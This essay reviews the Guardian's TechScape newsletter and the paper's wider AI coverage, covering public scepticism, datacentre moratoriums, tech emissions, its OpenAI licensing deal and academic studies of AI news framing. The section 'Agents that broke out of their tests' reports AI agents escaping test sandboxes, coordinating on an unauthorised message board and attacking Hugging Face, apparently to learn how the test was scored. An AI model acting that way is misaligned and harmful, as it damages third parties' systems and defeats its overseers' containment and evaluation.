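The issue of 24 March 2026, "Divide between Silicon Valley and ordinary people grows ever larger", said that Silicon Valley is convinced AI is the future while everyday Americans remain deeply sceptical, according to a summary by AInauten News. It also reported that Meta was cutting staff and putting the savings into AI.

The Meta item suggests one reason for the divide. Such a decision benefits shareholders and people who build AI systems, but hurts the people who worked there. People who are sceptical for this reason may understand the technology, and more impressive demonstrations won't persuade them. But "ordinary people" is a loose category. By July, workers at Google and Meta were taking collective action because they feared losing their jobs to AI, so the divide also existed within the companies.

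Datacentres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, gave the opposition something local to resist. In July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new datacentres, and Seattle had a moratorium too. Montgomery reported Trump's angry reaction to Hochul's decision in what looks like an ordinary news story.

His piece "Big tech's lofty climate goals wrecked by energy-hungry AI" is more likely to have been an issue of TechScape. It came out on Tuesday 7 July and ended with an unrelated item on Meta's troubles. Google's emissions had risen 25% in a year, a rate that would double them in a little over three years, and Amazon's had risen 16%. Both companies had promised to reach net zero, meaning they would add no greenhouse gas overall.

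The evidence for present harm is stronger here than in most of TechScape's AI coverage because it comes from the companies' own figures. AInauten News' *Big tech's lofty climate goals wrecked by energy-hungry AI* (2026) gives the Google and Amazon numbers, and a fuller version of the summary adds a 64% jump in one year at Meta and a 23% rise at Microsoft. The Microsoft figure measures the change since 2020, so it should not be ranked with the others. Amazon's total includes its delivery business, and AI cannot account for all of its increase. The conclusion probably still holds, since all four companies were turning to fossil fuels to power new datacentres.

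### Agents that broke out of their tests

In the summer of 2026 several companies admitted that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without supervision, had broken into other people's computers during safety tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a secure testing environment and breached Hugging Face. Meta made a similar admission in early August, a day after it launched an agent for writing code. According to Fortune (2026), Irregular, an outside company testing a Meta model, had accidentally given the model internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw. Anthropic had made a similar disclosure.

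Montgomery took this up on 18 August, as the second story in an issue about Meta's legal troubles. In his opening, which AInauten News' *Meta's legal jeopardy is growing by the day* quotes, he promised to discuss what AI means for cybersecurity "in an era of private cyberattacks". The private attacks were the result of a new order, signed by Trump, that allowed companies to carry out limited cyber-operations against foreign criminals under government direction. Montgomery argued that if companies are allowed to attack, and their software can already break into systems it was never meant to reach, AI could turn them into serious cyber powers and intensify competition with China.

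The connection is original and worrying, and it also turns a story about control into one about political power. Under Trump's policy, a person decides to attack and uses the software to do it, whereas in the tests nobody had decided to attack. METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. People who worry about catastrophic risk have predicted for years that systems would behave like this, pursuing their goals and treating the barriers around them as obstacles.

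TechScape had come close to that subject in May, when its issue on Trump's trip to Beijing included researchers' warnings about AI systems that could copy themselves and hack on an industrial scale. By August there was an actual case, which the newsletter covered in a discussion of government policy. The more basic problem was that the tests had failed to contain the AI systems being tested. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

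## How the Guardian's positions and interests bear on the newsletter

TechScape is one of several places where the Guardian publishes opinions about AI, and they look much alike on its website. On the afternoon of 20 October 2026, the paper published the TechScape issue on tech billionaires online. Less than five hours later it added "Americans, this is your chance to slap down the tech broligarchs", part of an opinion series called How We Win. RSS Parrot relays both in the same technology feed. A reader of both could easily have taken them for a campaign by the paper.

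### Who speaks for the Guardian

Only editorials give the view of the Guardian as an institution. They are unsigned, and their headlines usually begin "The Guardian view on". Reporters sign their news stories but should keep their opinions out of them. The opinion pages publish signed arguments, many by outsiders. Montgomery signs TechScape and is responsible for the opinions in it, so his doubts about Anthropic are not the paper's policy, and he is free to disagree with an editorial.

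### The February 2026 editorial

In February 2026 the Guardian published an editorial about safety staff leaving AI companies. Two researchers had just resigned. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and warned that advertising in ChatGPT would tempt the company to exploit what people had told the chatbot in confidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that the world was in peril but gave few details.

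The Guardian thought that some warnings about AI deserved attention, including those from departing safety staff, though it conceded to sceptics that many are vague and some come from people with something to gain. It said the staff were leaving because companies under pressure to make money push safety aside. It concluded that governments should regulate AI now.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about profit, and resignations are fairly weak evidence for that claim. People who are content with their employer's safety work don't write public letters about it, so the letters are a skewed sample. The companies' finances are better evidence, because a business that has promised to spend far more than it earns has an obvious reason to release products early and sell advertising.

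The call to regulate "now" is also debatable. Companies become harder to control as they grow richer and more useful to governments, which is a reason to act early. But if legislators write detailed rules for today's chatbots, the industry may have moved on before the rules take effect. People who favour regulation can also disagree about which rules to adopt, and a duty to publish safety tests is much easier to defend than a limit on what companies may build.

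Hern had reached a similar view in May 2024, when the departures from OpenAI made him doubt that the industry could police itself, though he did not make a demand as the editorial did. Montgomery shares the paper's suspicion of the profit motive, but in June 2026 he applied it to a warning from Anthropic, asking why the company was calling for a pause just as it prepared to sell shares. This is consistent with the editorial, which accepted that some warnings are self-interested.

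### The range of views in the paper

The rest of the paper is more varied than its editorials. At the end of December 2025 Robert Booth, who now has Hern's old job of UK technology editor, reported from an office block in Berkeley, California, where researchers examine advanced AI models and try to predict what disasters the models could cause. Booth gave serious attention to people with fears that many readers would find far-fetched, such as a coup by AI systems.

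On 23 October 2026, by contrast, the Guardian reported that some experts doubted Anthropic's study of how AI had changed jobs inside the company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which the company had published a week earlier, found that it was hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions as its use of AI agents grew. By August, the agents that staff worked with interactively worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff also wrote more code and closed more sales per person.

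An hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio of six to one doesn't show how much of the useful work agents do. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new tools, but people may adopt tools when they have the most to do. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells the agents. Not all of the findings would help sell them, though, since even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic is also unusually far ahead in using AI, which the study presents as an advantage because the company might show what will happen elsewhere.

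The Guardian's article opened with an earlier warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Other contributors disagreed about AI's effect on jobs that same week. On 20 October Madhu Shashanka, a chief technology officer, argued in an opinion piece that AI could never replace workers' judgment. Three days later the Guardian published an article on whether a job guarantee was the answer to mass unemployment caused by AI.

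The computer outages of November 2026 divided the paper in a similar way. TechScape had asked on 17 November whether readers felt that nothing worked. On 20 November the journalist Garrison Lovely went much further in "Will AI break the internet?", an opinion piece that RSS Parrot also lists. Lovely argued that the most advanced models can exploit software flaws faster than people can fix them, and that the risks go far beyond computing. The piece frames AI as a catastrophic risk, a subject TechScape has mostly approached through politics. On 22 November the news desk reported that people had become convinced the world's systems were under attack, and its headline listed "conspiracy theories" alongside hacks and AI, which left open whether those people were right.

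### The Guardian's rules on using AI

The Guardian published its approach to generative AI in June 2023. It promised to use the technology to benefit readers and its own journalism, and to respect the people who create and own content. A journalist who wants to include a significant amount of AI-generated material must show a specific benefit, have a human oversee the work and get a senior editor's permission. The paper also promised to tell readers when it includes such material.

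The same year, the Guardian updated its editorial code for the first time since 2011. MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Updates Its Editorial Code* reports that the new version was more than 30 pages long. In it, the Guardian warned that generative AI raises problems of bias, plagiarism and ownership, and called such material "not reliable or consistent". Chatbots made simple mistakes much more often when the Guardian wrote this, but the concern about ownership has lasted.

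The rules apply to TechScape as they do to the rest of the paper, so Montgomery could not secretly have a chatbot write an issue. They also commit the Guardian to a position on a subject the newsletter covers. The company promised that, when choosing AI tools, it would consider how far their makers had addressed "permissioning, transparency and fair reward". OpenAI was an awkward choice by that standard, since The New York Times was suing it for training models on the newspaper's journalism without permission.

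### The agreement with OpenAI

Before the deal, Chris Moran, the Guardian's head of editorial innovation, told Press Gazette that the Guardian had sold access to a stream of its articles for several years, but no AI company had asked to buy it. Yet news made up a significant part of the web pages that companies use to train models, so they were apparently getting the Guardian's articles for free.

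OpenAI and Guardian Media Group, the newspaper's parent company, announced their agreement on 14 February 2025. It lets ChatGPT use the Guardian's reporting and archive as a source, with attribution and links. The Guardian also gets ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, to develop products and tools. OpenAI (2025) promised users "extended summaries" of Guardian journalism, while the Guardian's statement, quoted by Press Gazette, mentions "attributed short summaries and article extracts". The difference matters to a publisher because a long summary gives readers less reason to open the article.

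Press Gazette reported that the Guardian would receive compensation. *Former Guardian blogger alarmed that work included in OpenAI deal* (Waugh, 2025) reports that four months later the company had still not disclosed whether any of it was cash. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't mention whether OpenAI may train models on the articles.

Dean Burnett, a neuroscientist who had written more than 300 articles for the Guardian, did not want an AI trained on his work. He was one of several freelance contributors who objected that nobody had consulted or paid them. He argued that when another outlet republishes an article, the writer at least gets credit and perhaps some book sales, but gets neither when a chatbot is trained on it. OpenAI's promise of attribution partly addresses his objection, though a link to the Guardian benefits the newspaper more than it benefits Burnett.

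A spokesperson told Waugh that such deals help to pay for the Guardian's journalism and that its approach to compensating journalists is the same as for its other agreements. That may be consistent, but it doesn't address the complaint about consent. By contrast, the Norwegian publisher Schibsted paid its staff 6,000 kroner (about £434) a year and left freelance work out of its deal with OpenAI.

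The Guardian had also joined a lawsuit against the Canadian AI company Cohere over its alleged use of publishers' work without permission. The suit was filed the day before the OpenAI announcement.

### Whether the agreement affects TechScape

The deal with OpenAI could create a conflict of interest even if the company never complains to an editor. A writer who knows that OpenAI helps to fund the newsroom might choose gentler words, or another subject, without being asked. Readers would not know which articles a writer had decided against. They also don't know what the deal is worth, so they can't tell how much the Guardian would lose if OpenAI ended it.

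The Guardian's journalists and commercial staff depend on the same income, so they share an interest in its commercial deals even though they work in separate departments. The usual reply to this concern is that commercial staff make the deals and journalists decide what to publish. The Guardian also has some structural protection, because its owner, the Scott Trust, exists to safeguard its editorial independence and there are no shareholders to demand a dividend.

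The issues show little sign of favouring OpenAI. Since the agreement, Montgomery has written unflatteringly about the company's products and leaders, and he has treated Anthropic with about the same suspicion. The news desk's reporting on OpenAI has been no more favourable. Over two days in October 2026, the desk reported that eight US states had accused OpenAI of coaching children to harm themselves, that the company's 110 London staff had received an average of £2.3m each, and that the discovery of a hidden recorder in one of its offices had led to an employee's arrest.

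This is decent evidence against crude favouritism, but weaker evidence about subjects TechScape may not have covered. The most likely omission is publishers' deals with AI companies. The New Publishing Standard, a trade publication, complained that the Guardian covered its own agreement only by posting the press release on its press office page. If so, many TechScape readers may not have heard of the agreement.

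It is unclear whether TechScape itself discloses the agreement. Montgomery opens *Anthropic surges as OpenAI struggles to keep up* by promising to discuss Anthropic's "meteoric rise, both theological and financial" and Silicon Valley's spending on California politics. The opening does not mention the deal, but writers often put a disclosure beside the passage it concerns or at the end. The American site Vox adds a note about its publisher's agreement with OpenAI, and Platformer's columnist discloses his personal link to Anthropic. TechScape could easily add a similar sentence.

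The Guardian's interests also conflict with those of AI companies. It competes with chatbots for readers and wants copyright law to make AI companies pay for journalism. On 20 November 2026 an opinion piece about Australian policy warned that "artists, creatives and journalists" would be "the sacrificial lamb" if the government gave way to the industry. The argument may well be right, but a newspaper has a stake in it. TechScape could therefore be too hard on AI companies over copying, as well as too soft on OpenAI.

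### What academic studies show

Researchers have included the Guardian in large studies of AI coverage, though these contain almost nothing about TechScape. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, including the Guardian, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. After removing duplicates and articles that did not mention AI, they had 5,846 articles, with about 49,000 sentences explicitly about AI.

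They used software to label each sentence with "semantic frames", a term from linguistics for the kind of situation a word evokes. For example, in a question about why artists are warning against AI-generated images, "warning" evokes a warning frame, with the artists as the speakers. This is narrower than a journalist's choice of what to make central, because the software would count a sentence about danger even in an article mainly about profits. Two people also sorted samples of sentences by theme to see what sort of danger writers had in mind.

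Media attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Articles linked AI more closely with dangers and risks, gave more space to experts and political leaders, and seem to have described different kinds of threat than before. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. Their figures combine the Guardian with sites as different as Fox News and BuzzFeed, so they can't show whether the Guardian changed more or less than the others.

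Earlier work is less useful here. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) describes a study by Sun and colleagues that identified fourteen topics, including jobs, health care and the economy, in AI coverage by the Guardian and three American newspapers. The study covered 1977 to 2019, before TechScape began. Another study, which Ryazanov and colleagues summarise, found that a few journalists wrote a disproportionate share of AI coverage. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in the sample. A regular writer can evidently have a lot of influence over what readers learn about AI.

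The 2024 study of ChatGPT's effect may have included TechScape in its sample, because the researchers searched the Guardian's whole website and Hern's issue on ChatGPT came out during the period they covered. But they did not treat newsletters as a separate category or collect authors' names, so they could not separate his issues from the rest of the Guardian's coverage.
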